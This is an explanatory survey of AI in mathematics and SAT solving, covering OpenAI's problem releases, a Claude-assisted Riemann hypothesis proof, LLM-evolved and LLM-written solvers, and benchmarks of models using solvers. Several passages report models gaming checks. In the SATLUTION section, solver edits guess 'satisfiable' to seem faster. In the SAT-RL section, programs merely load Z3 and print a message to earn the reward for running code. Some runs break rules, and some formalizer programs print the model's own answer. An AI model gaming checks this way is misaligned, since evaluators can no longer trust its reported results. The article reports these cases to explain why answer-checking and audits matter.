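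| October release | Problems | Share of all problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Posed to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Full or partial result | 372 | 9% |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |
| Result is a counterexample | 78 | 2% |

Of the 372 problems, 63 per cent were solved in full and 27 per cent had special cases solved. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42 per cent. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45 per cent, so the rate probably depends heavily on how the company picks the problems. The 372 include 90 of the 500 highest-ranked problems on a list compiled with AI.

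Most of OpenAI's results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. A few results used much more. If the average leaves out failed attempts, and those used as much time as the successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each problem with a result.

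The results cover a wide range of subjects. *OpenAI Math Collection*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to some problems. Another result shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points one unit apart must have different colours. Seven colours are enough, so the minimum is six or seven. Leech and colleagues also describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other manuscripts in the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October.

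An error in one manuscript can also invalidate others. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. In its notes on the release, quoted by Fortnow, OpenAI warns that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

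On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture about waves, which implies the Kakeya conjecture about how little space a needle needs to turn around. Another refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every algorithm for a form of SAT must be. The third concerns quantum field theory.

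### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result in the October release, which was soon superseded, concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, places all the zeros that matter on the line where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper, which has a Lean proof, showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros from a strip of any fixed width. With this bound, the usual estimate of the number of primes below 10²⁴ could be wrong by roughly 10²¹, compared with roughly 10¹² under the Riemann hypothesis.

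On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge reports having the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simpler setting, one of which was already new, and finding the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there on, by this account, Claude was far ahead.

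One step illustrates Claude's part. The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument about a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His argument uses functions that vanish several times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, which are constructions that carry functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another. The chain's length was surprising, at √X for a sum of length X.

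Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Lean accepted all of them, that a second, independently written checker agreed, and that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community also verified the proof. A shortened version followed on 25 November.

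### Originality and understanding

Sutherland gives a reason to be modest about the models' achievements. Once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students spend less time on it, so an easy solution can stay undiscovered for decades. Sutherland expects language models to keep finding such solutions. The cycle double cover proof fits this explanation well, and the result about zeros above 7/8 fits it in part. Leech and colleagues quote an assessment of the latter's originality as "nothing much", and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also note that it proves a new sieve, and quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

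The explanation is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis itself, which mathematicians had not neglected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that until then one could reasonably suspect that the famous problems AI had solved happened to be easy for it. People had named the hypothesis in advance as the test, so nobody could have chosen it after the fact. The argument has force, but an expert chose the direction, and Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since student days. The 1946 geometry problem is better evidence of what a model can do alone, since the model refuted without human help a conjecture that specialists had believed for decades. More than nine in ten of the 4,000 problems of October, however, remained without any result.

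Whether a proof helps people understand a result is a separate dispute, because a correct proof can explain nothing to its readers. One view is that a checked theorem is useful even if no one has read its proof. Many results in number theory that assumed some form of the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. Four other papers in the October release cite the result about zeros above 7/8, and Leech and colleagues point to a later paper that builds on it.

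People who want more than Lean's verification of a proof say that the work is only half done. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". By the end of that month, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. People studied the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture within a few weeks without organised groups, and those who understood it could see which related conjectures it settled and where the method stopped working. *Graph Puzzles III.1* compares its five sets with OpenAI's eight, and *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026), which two language models helped to draft, studies how many covers a graph has.

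TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the Riemann proof unreadable to humans. Alpöge agrees that a full written version would be a "huge, unreadable document", but expects the argument to become much simpler, probably soon, and plans to explain it in talks and in a proper paper. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but the draft of 22 November proves none of them outright.

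## Language models that write search programs and SAT solvers

A language model can also help settle a mathematical question without writing a proof. It can write a program that searches for an object, such as a large set of points with some property. Anyone can then check the object without having to trust the model or the program. The same method can improve SAT solvers. The model rewrites part of a solver's code, and a test shows whether the new version is faster.

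### Write, run, score, repeat

A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs each new version and scores it. In each round, the model receives the code of some of the best versions so far and writes another. The evaluator discards the new version if it crashes or breaks a rule, and otherwise stores it with its score for later rounds. Most new versions are worse than the old ones, but they only waste computing time.

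FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, started this line of work. One of its targets was the cap set problem. The points in this problem have coordinates 0, 1 or 2, which are added modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a set of these points with no three on a line, meaning no three distinct points add up to zero in every coordinate. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

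A simple program can build a cap set by going through the points in some order and adding each one unless it completes a line with two points already added. In two dimensions there are nine points and every order gives a cap set of four, but in eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and the size depends heavily on the order. FunSearch kept this program fixed and had a language model rewrite only the function that ranks the points. The best version gave a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

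According to *AutoSAT*, by Sun, Ye and colleagues, FunSearch maintained several separate populations of programs and needed a great many requests to the model. Later systems often need far fewer. Some keep a single program and replace it whenever a new version scores better.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in 2025. It lets a language model edit a whole file of up to several hundred lines and can test each version for hours (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*). AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that with a method that also speeds up the multiplication of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also found a way to place 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same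 size. The previous record was 592.

Once the loop has found an object, it does not matter whether the program that produced it would work on any other problem. But a solver has to work on formulas that nobody has tried yet, so its developers need to hold back some formulas for a final test. A solver can also become faster by giving wrong answers, so the evaluator has to check the answers as well as the running time.

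### Elliptic curves of high rank

The best-known record of this kind from 2026 concerns elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B with rational A and B. Jennifer Park of Ohio State University told Quanta Magazine that finding points on these curves with two rational coordinates is one of the oldest problems in mathematics. One such point usually leads to others. On the curve y² = x³ − 2, the tangent at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000). Drawing more tangents and lines through known points, and reflecting points in the horizontal axis, produces every rational point on this curve from (3, 5) alone, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 30 needs 30 independent starting points, not counting a finite number of special points. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

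Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29 in 2024. The research group Epoch AI then made rank 30 a challenge problem for AI. A solution to its problem, *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, consists of the five coefficients of a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points, which a program can check. A curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard on 20 August 2026, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. The leaderboard credits both to Claude with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. By November the record was 32.

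| Object | Old bound | New bound | Found with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cap set in eight dimensions | at least 496 | at least 512 | FunSearch |
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 complex matrices | at most 49 | at most 48 | AlphaEvolve |
| Spheres touching a central one in eleven dimensions | at least 592 | at least 593 | AlphaEvolve |
| Highest rank of an elliptic curve | at least 29 | at least 32 | AI-assisted searches, 2026 |

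Each result gives a bound in one direction only. Finding a cap set of 512 points doesn't rule out one of 513. The curves found in August are known to have rank exactly 30 and 31 only if we assume two conjectures, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. That form has to cover a function attached to each curve, so Alpöge's proof for Dirichlet L-functions isn't enough.

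Epoch AI had chosen the problem in the hope that an AI solution would involve a useful new idea. But in November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that the searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The technique starts with a family of curves that nearly all have many independent points, and searches the family for members with even more. The record number of independent points had taken eighteen years to rise from 28 to 29, and then stood for about two years. It rose to 30 and 31 within a few days in August 2026, so people had probably not pushed the known technique to its limit.

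### Rewriting parts of a SAT solver

A SAT solver contains many rules of thumb, such as when to restart and which learned clauses to delete. Experts find these rules largely by trial and error, which makes the rules a natural target for the loop. In AutoSAT, Sun and colleagues first asked language models for a complete clause-learning solver, but the results were too simple to compete. They then gave the models EasySAT, a working solver of a few hundred lines, and had them rewrite its rules for one set of formulas at a time. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets and the much stronger Kissat on 4, even after a program had tuned the settings of both.

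The same group's AutoModSAT uses a solver with seven replaceable functions (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*). In the experiments, one copy of the model DeepSeek-V3 writes a new function, another assesses it and a third repairs code that fails. AutoModSAT had the best score on 8 of 11 sets of formulas against Kissat and CaDiCaL, again with tuned settings. The improvements carried over to new formulas of the same kind but not reliably to other kinds.

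One of its rewritten functions decides when to restart. It keeps a fast-changing and a slow-changing running average of a score that is higher for worse learned clauses. The solver restarts when the fast average is more than 1.2 times the slow one, which means the recent clauses are unusually poor. This improved on the original rule, but Kissat and CaDiCaL already use restart rules of the same type.

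The tuned version of Kissat performed far better than AutoModSAT on a set of number puzzles called Zamkeller. Most of its advantage came from switching off two steps that simplify the formula. AutoModSAT couldn't do the same because its seven functions don't control those steps. When Sun and colleagues switched them off by hand, AutoModSAT improved but was still far behind Kissat.

### SATLUTION

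SATLUTION, a system from Nvidia, lets language models change the entire solver. Yu and colleagues gave two Claude models the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, four of them versions of Kissat. In each of 70 rounds, one model studied the latest results and planned changes, and the other edited the code. The rules forbade running several solvers side by side or recognising particular formulas.

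Each new version first had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas. It then had to solve harder ones with known answers, while separate programs checked every satisfying assignment and every proof file. Versions that passed ran on all 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Yu and colleagues used 800 computing nodes, enough to test two versions at once with one formula per node.

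The system discarded 24 versions in all, 11 because they crashed on some formulas, 4 because they failed the checks of answers or proofs, and 9 because they were much slower. The written rules mattered. In an earlier trial without them, 7 versions out of 20 rounds failed and 8 more were much slower. Some changes made the solver guess that a formula was satisfiable and stop early, which would have looked like a big gain in speed if nobody had checked the answers.

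The choice of score also affected the outcome. At first Yu and colleagues mainly showed the models how many formulas each version solved, and the solver improved most on unsatisfiable formulas. After round 33 they also showed the competition's own score, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. The solver then improved mostly on satisfiable formulas. The researchers had withheld this score until then to discourage changes that would improve it without making the solver better in general.

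Yu and colleagues then tested the finished solvers on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition, which had not been used in the 70 rounds. The best one solved 347. On the same machines, the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up 331. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report official figures of 327 and 321 in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher counts in their own runs to hardware, so the fair comparison is with 334. The lead of 13 formulas is modest, but it is more than four times the gap between the winner and the runner-up in the same runs.

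SATLUTION was not entered in the 2025 competition, and its code is not public, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test. Yu and colleagues call the official winner human-designed, but its developers had also used language models. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (2025), Ding, Luo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose them and Claude 3.7 to write the code. For the winning solver, they mainly changed one function, which chooses between rules for selecting variables. SATLUTION's result therefore compares a large rewrite by language models with a small one.

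People also did more than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. The fully automatic version often ran into problems, and people had to intervene when it produced wrong answers or memory errors. In later rounds they chose the overall direction, because the models had too little knowledge of SAT solving to produce good ideas. The whole process cost less than $20,000, including about $1,900 for the models and $9,000 to $13,500 for about 90,000 processor hours.

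### Solvers written from scratch

More recent models can write a complete solver, unlike the models in the AutoSAT experiments. One example from July 2026 is CoreForge, a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of finding an assignment that breaks as few clauses as possible. For example, every assignment breaks at least two of the clauses (x), (not x), (y) and (not y), because the first two can't both hold and neither can the last two. CoreForge uses a SAT solver to find such conflicting groups, called cores, and each new core raises the proven minimum number of broken clauses.

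*Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex wrote the solver CoreForge from about 30 research papers, without access to the code of any other MaxSAT solver. They produced more than 25,000 lines of code in four weeks. People chose the papers, ran the tests and decided which changes to keep, but didn't inspect the code by hand.

The final versions gave no wrong answers on 417 formulas from a 2024 competition, though tests on random formulas had exposed errors during development. Even if a formula counts as solved when any of CoreForge's three versions solved it, CoreForge missed 25 formulas that the hand-made solver UWrMaxSat solved, and solved 9 that UWrMaxSat missed. It missed 41 that maxcdcl solved, and solved 19 that maxcdcl missed. Most of the missed formulas came from a few families, so the gap may be easier to close than it appears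 from the totals.

A solver can also be specialised to a single family of formulas. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write separate solvers for 189 families of formulas from more than twenty years of competitions. The model could use 80 per cent of each family while developing a solver, and the researchers tested the solver on the remaining 20 per cent. On average, each solver took an hour and a half to write and cost $37.

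Green and colleagues compared each specialised solver with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on that family's practice formulas. The specialised solvers did better on 121 of the 189 families. Across all 189, their scores were about five times as good on average, including the time to check the answers. One solver, for formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard, identifies the problem from the clauses and proves without searching that the board has too few rows. The gains vary widely. In one family, a solver scored 917 times as well as the competition winner before checking, but its proofs took so long to check that it ended up worse.

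To prevent cheating, Green and colleagues turned off general internet access, because the model might otherwise have found the held-back formulas. They also audited every run and repeated the seven that broke the rules.

| System | Starting point | What the models could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSAT | a solver of a few hundred lines | its rules of thumb | beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets, Kissat on 4 |
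| AutoModSAT | a simple modular solver | seven functions | best on 8 of 11 sets |
| SATLUTION | five solvers from 2024 | all the code | solved 347 of 400 formulas, against 334 for the 2025 winner |
| CoreForge (MaxSAT) | about 30 papers | all the code | 16 and 22 formulas behind two leading solvers |
| Specialised solvers | sample formulas | all the code | better on 121 of 189 families |

### AI-written solvers in the 2026 competition

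The SAT Competition's organisers created separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers for 2026, with their own awards. These solvers can't win the regular prizes, according to the competition's *Competition Tracks*. Green and colleagues report that a general-purpose solver assembled from more than a hundred of their early specialised solvers "won the SAT track". They probably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas, because satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track overall, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by a research group that also competed. It is also unclear whether their solver came first among all entrants or only among the AI-generated ones.

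### Better engineering or new methods

Most of the gains come from better use of known methods. Green and colleagues classified the strategies in 567 of their solvers and found at least forty strategies, all from the literature. SATLUTION combined known techniques such as symmetry breaking with rules that adjust the solver's settings as it runs. Yu and colleagues couldn't tell which changes mattered, because they added more than 10,000 lines of code that depend on one another.

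In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), language models improved cvc5 on several kinds of problems by changing only its settings. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), Lv, Zhang and colleagues tested four coding agents on scheduling, routing and industrial planning. The agents improved strong existing programs, and several of the gains held on new problems. But on EAX, a leading program for finding short round trips through many cities, they gained no more than a simple change to one setting would have. When they wrote programs from scratch, they beat the human-written programs on a scheduling problem but fell far behind on round trips and on two of the three industrial problems.

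Choosing the right known method can still matter greatly. Some formulas require certain groups of variables to contain an even or odd number of true values. Clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for these formulas, while Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time. A program that recognises such a formula and switches to elimination avoids this exponential growth.

CoreForge contains the clearest attempt at a new technique. It briefly tries eight ways of finding cores, then chooses one for the main search. People came up with the idea, developed it with ChatGPT and had Codex write the code. The technique helps with some formulas and slows the solver down on others.

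The models may also have learned some of these methods from existing solvers. DeepSeek-V3 was released in December 2024, long after the 2023 competition solvers became public, so it may have already read AutoModSAT's restart rule. SATLUTION's models are less likely to have seen the 2025 entries, because the organisers announced the results on 14 August 2025 and Yu and colleagues cited them on 29 August. However, the models did have the complete code of the 2024 solvers, by design.

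Only 184 of the 400 formulas in the 2025 competition were new submissions. Another 116 were older submissions that the organisers had not used before, and 100 came from an earlier anniversary track. The developers of the five starting solvers could have tuned their programs on some of the older formulas, but so could the developers of the 2025 winner.

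## Using a SAT solver and a language model on the same problem

A language model can write a proof about graphs of every size, but it needs a statement to prove. A SAT solver can find examples that suggest the right statement when they are too hard to find by hand. In *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (2026), Przybocki, Mackey, Heule and colleagues used both to answer a question from 1982. The paper includes the attempts that failed, which makes it fairly clear what each program and each person contributed.

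### Graphs that any single change would spoil

A graph is R(s,t)-good if it has no s vertices that are all joined to one another and no t vertices without any edges between them. An R(s,t)-good graph is doubly saturated if adding any missing edge would create s vertices that are all joined and removing any edge would create t vertices with no edges between them. The definition excludes graphs with every possible edge or with none.

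The simplest example is a ring of five vertices, with s and t both equal to 3. Adding an edge creates a triangle. Removing one leaves a path whose two ends and middle vertex have no edges between them. In 1980 Albertson and Berman asked whether there were any other such graphs. Grinstead and Roberts found three more in 1982 and asked whether there were others, but work on the question then stopped.

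A complete list of R(4,4)-good graphs already existed, and six of them are doubly saturated, with between 13 and 17 vertices. There are far too many R(4,5)-good graphs to list, about 3 × 10¹⁹ by one estimate, so Przybocki and colleagues used a SAT solver instead.

The formula has one variable for each pair of vertices, true if an edge joins them. It is easy to forbid s = 4 vertices that are all joined to each other, or t = 5 with no edges between them. Double saturation is harder to express, because for every missing edge the formula must require a group of vertices that the edge would complete. The number of clauses in a direct encoding grows like n^s + n^t for n vertices. The researchers instead added a variable for each pair i, j and each other vertex k, true if k is chosen for that pair's group. If i and j are not joined, the clauses require every chosen vertex to be joined to both of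 them and to every other chosen vertex, and at least s − 2 vertices to be chosen. The largest set of clauses has one for each pair i, j combined with each pair of possible members, so its size grows like n⁴, whatever s and t are. For 19 vertices, this set has 23,256 clauses, and the matching rule for removing edges needs the same number.

With symmetry breaking added, the solver showed that no doubly saturated R(4,5)-good graph has 18 or fewer vertices. At 19 vertices, CaDiCaL had not finished after a day on one processor core. The researchers then guessed that a solution might be circulant, like some of the R(4,4) examples. In a circulant graph the vertices sit in a circle, and whether two of them are joined depends only on the distance between them. With 19 vertices there are nine possible distances, so there are only 512 combinations. Joining vertices at distances 4, 5, 6 and 8 gives a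 solution. Later the parallel solver Mallob solved the formula without the circulant restriction and found the same graph with its vertices renumbered.

### From nine graphs to a theorem

The formula needs a clause for every set of t vertices, so it becomes unusable as t grows. For t = 12 and 61 vertices, it would need about 1.7 trillion clauses. The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT-5.1 Pro to look for circulant graphs with s = 4 and t from 6 to 12. It wrote search programs and found a graph for each t, which brought the collection to nine.

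The researchers then asked ChatGPT for a general rule. It quickly noticed that every graph had 6t − 11 vertices, but the distances showed no obvious pattern. The researchers steered it away from approaches they found unpromising, such as studying the graphs' spectra, and towards patterns in the distances. The search was harder because different lists of distances can describe the same graph. For example, multiplying the distances 1, 3, 4 and 9 by 8 gives 8, 24, 32 and 72, which on a circle of 19 places are the distances 8, 5, 6 and 4. ChatGPT rewrote all nine lists in a standard form, and after a few rounds it found the rule that two vertices are joined if their distance is 1 or leaves a remainder of 3 or 4 when divided by 6.

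ChatGPT couldn't prove that the rule always works. The researchers tried again when ChatGPT-5.4 Pro came out, and it produced a proof and a simpler description of the same graphs. With m = t − 2, the distances are m and every integer from 2m + 1 to 3m. For t = 5, they are 3, 7, 8 and 9.

The proof is elementary. Suppose four vertices are all joined to one another. The four gaps between them around the circle add up to 6m + 1, and each gap is either m or at least 2m + 1. If two gaps were at least 2m + 1, the total would be at least 6m + 2, so at least three gaps equal m. Two of these are next to each other, which puts two of the vertices at distance 2m, but vertices at that distance are not joined. A similar counting argument rules out t vertices with no edges between them. For the other half of the claim, the proof gives the group of vertices that each change creates. With t = 5 and the vertices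 numbered from 0 to 18, joining 0 and 1 leaves 0, 1, 8 and 11 all joined to one another, and removing the edge between 0 and 3 leaves no edges between 18, 0, 1, 3 and 5.

The researchers also wanted a Lean proof, so they had Gemini 3 Deep Think write out the argument in great detail and gave the result to Harmonic's Aristotle. On its second attempt, Aristotle produced a Lean proof of more than 1,000 lines. For the published version, people edited the model's proof and removed some unnecessary case distinctions.

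The final theorem doesn't depend on any solver run. The solver's lasting contribution is showing that 19 is the smallest possible number of vertices for R(4,5). Nobody knows whether 6t − 11 is the smallest number for every t. Gemini 3.1 Deep Think used a 1965 theorem by Hajnal to prove a much weaker lower bound for all s and t. That bound is 2s + 2t − 7 vertices, or 11 for s = 4 and t = 5.

When the researchers applied the same method to s = 3, the solver found a graph with 20 vertices for t = 7 and showed that no smaller one exists. ChatGPT-5.1 Pro helped find a pattern of circulant graphs with 5t − 10 vertices for odd t from 17 upwards. The researchers have checked the pattern up to t = 63 but have not proved it. They think the problem suited their method because small cases are informative but hard to work out by hand, and because the proofs were likely to be elementary.

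### Language models without a solver

Models that write proofs of this kind can still be poor at the work a solver does. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 models random 3-SAT formulas, whose clauses all have three entries. Large formulas of this type are almost always satisfiable if they have fewer than about 4.26 clauses per variable, and almost never if they have more. With 75 variables, most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, even well above that threshold. The models also had to report how many choices the search had needed. A solver needs the most choices near the threshold, but the counts most models reported did not peak there.

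A model that always answers "satisfiable" can score well on a badly balanced test. Zhang and colleagues therefore took unsatisfiable formulas and made each one satisfiable by a single edit, such as negating one entry or deleting one clause. They used MiniSat to find the correct answers, and a model got credit for a pair only if it judged both formulas correctly. Under this rule, always answering "satisfiable" scores zero and random guessing scores 25 per cent on average. GPT-5 got 79 per cent of the pairs right with 25 variables and 35 per cent with 50, though only about a fifth of its runs finished with 50. Models not built for long reasoning typically scored below 20 per cent on formulas with 25 or more variables.

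In 2-SAT every clause has two literals, and a simple algorithm solves it in linear time. GPT-5 still did very well on 2-SAT pairs with 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 had begun to call almost every formula satisfiable. So formula length was not the main difficulty, at least for GPT-5.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026), Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues had newer models write programs for 12 NP-complete problems and for a similar but easy version of each. The researchers wrote descriptions that disguised the problems as practical tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed all the tests for 76.9 per cent of the 3-SAT descriptions and 97.4 per cent of the 2-SAT ones. Allowing ten times as much running time made little difference overall, so most failures came from programs that crashed or gave wrong answers. The 3-SAT score is a doubtful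 measure of ability, though, because the much weaker Gemma-3-27B got 78.7 per cent.

### What solver access changes

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tools on language models using 329 problems of 39 types, including Latin squares, Ramsey graphs and scheduling. A model must either produce a solution, which a program checks, or state that none exists. The study tested models with reasoning alone, and again with up to eight rounds of running Python programs with SAT and SMT solvers installed.

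| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |

The average gain was 28 percentage points for the six leading models and about 20 for all twelve. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged whether a solution existed in 72 per cent of cases. But it usually couldn't produce a solution that passed the check, so it scored below the 30.7 per cent that a program would get by always answering "no solution". All the scores are somewhat low by design, because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

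Not all of the gain came from solvers. The two Claude models mostly wrote simple loops that tried every possibility, while Grok used the SMT solver Z3 in 44 per cent of its Python runs. Most models also needed several attempts to get a program working. When Pati and colleagues cut off the recorded runs after four rounds, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. The models hadn't known about any limit, so they might have done better if they had planned for four rounds.

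The newest models are far better at constructing objects, but they still do better when they can run code. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) scored models on 69 construction problems, such as colouring as many numbers as possible under Schur's rule. A score of 100 means matching the reference solutions on average. With code and web access, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 92 to 143 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 70 to 180. With these tools, Astra matched 29 of the 30 references that are the best published constructions and beat none, though it may have found some of them on the web. Without tools, it built a graph with 203 vertices for one problem where the record is 364.

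### Stating the problem or writing the search

A model with access to a solver can still write its own search. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, compared these options by having three models write programs for 100 kinds of combinatorial problem. The models wrote a complete search in Python, a Python program that states the problem for the constraint solver CP-SAT, or a description for the same solver in the modelling language MiniZinc. The researchers ran the programs on 4,577 instances, for up to 256 seconds each.

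| Share of instances solved correctly | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 29% | 63% | 61% |
| Python that calls the solver | 44% | 70% | 72% |
| MiniZinc with the same solver | 30% | 52% | 54% |

All three models did best when they stated the problem in Python and left the search to the solver. The weak MiniZinc results can't be due to the solver, so they probably arose because the models know Python better. When a MiniZinc program did return an answer, it was right about 90 per cent of the time, more often than with either of the other methods.

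Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from programs that called the solver, and all came from mistranslating the problem. In 38 per cent the model had left out one or two constraints from a long description, in 36 per cent it had misunderstood the answer format, and in 16 per cent it had encoded a famous problem similar to the one it was given. Such programs accept false solutions, but checking the solutions directly reveals the errors.

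When the models were asked to make their programs faster, they added tighter bounds without proof in 13.5 per cent of the solver programs. This introduced a more dangerous kind of error, because a wrong bound can exclude every genuine solution. GPT-5.3-Codex's bounds were usually correct, but many of DeepSeek's were guesses. The typical gain in speed was between 3 and 12 per cent, and DeepSeek's share of correct answers with the Python solver programs fell from 44 to 37 per cent.

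A program that calls a solver may not use it to find the answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues told three models to state problems for a solver without solving them. In 85 per cent of cases the models tried out values in their reasoning anyway, often until they had a complete answer. Most of the programs then ran their own search, so this effort was wasted. But 9 per cent copied some or all of the model's answer, and a few just printed it. When that answer was wrong, the 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32 per cent of the programs that ran their own search were correct. Replacing the problem's numbers with placeholders, and giving the program the numbers only when it ran, removed nearly all of this behaviour without reducing accuracy.

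A language model can also help a solver during its search. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) reports that three models each substantially increased the number of formulas that Z3 and cvc5 solved. The model with the longest reasoning was less successful, because it often took nearly ten minutes per answer and had time for at most two rounds.

### Training models to call solvers

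In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained small models to write better encodings. They first showed the models worked examples of solver programs, then rewarded them on logic puzzles that earlier researchers had generated from SAT formulas. The models earned rewards for a correct final answer and for a solver program that ran. A further reward depended on the encoding, which Z3 could compare with the known original formula by checking whether any assignment satisfied one but not the other.

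A nine-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.1 to 97.2 per cent on new puzzles of the same kind, compared with 93.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The starting score understates the model's ability because most of its early answers were in the wrong format. On puzzles of other kinds, its score rose from 33.9 to 59.9 per cent, still below Claude Sonnet 5's 72.5 per cent.

Without the reward for a correct encoding, the model still gave the right answer to 91.2 per cent of the puzzles, but only 80.6 per cent of its encodings were right. Some of its programs only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which earned the reward for code that runs. Checking only the final answers would have missed much of this. The equivalence check needs a correct formula to compare against, and for an open problem nobody may have one.

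### Heule's division of labour

In the Quanta Magazine interview of November 2025, Heule proposed that a language model split a statement into lemmas for a solver to settle, with Lean checking the whole proof. The solver would also check that the pieces cover every case, as it does in cube-and-conquer. When a lemma is false, the solver would return a counterexample, ideally the smallest one, and the model would use it to propose a better lemma. Heule also hoped that models would take over the encoding, his own speciality, and said the main difficulty is making sure that the translation is correct. The errors that Wang and colleagues found suggest that translation is still the weak point.

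The Ramsey result used all three kinds of program, but arranged them differently. The solver supplied examples and ruled out small sizes at the beginning, but it proved no lemma in the final argument. The model didn't divide the theorem into finite pieces for a solver, because it could prove the whole statement itself. The cycle double cover proof didn't need a solver either. Heule's scheme therefore seems most useful for theorems that reduce to a large finite check, such as the empty hexagon theorem. Przybocki and colleagues knew of no earlier case study that combined SAT solvers and language models in this way, so there is little evidence about how often the full scheme would work.

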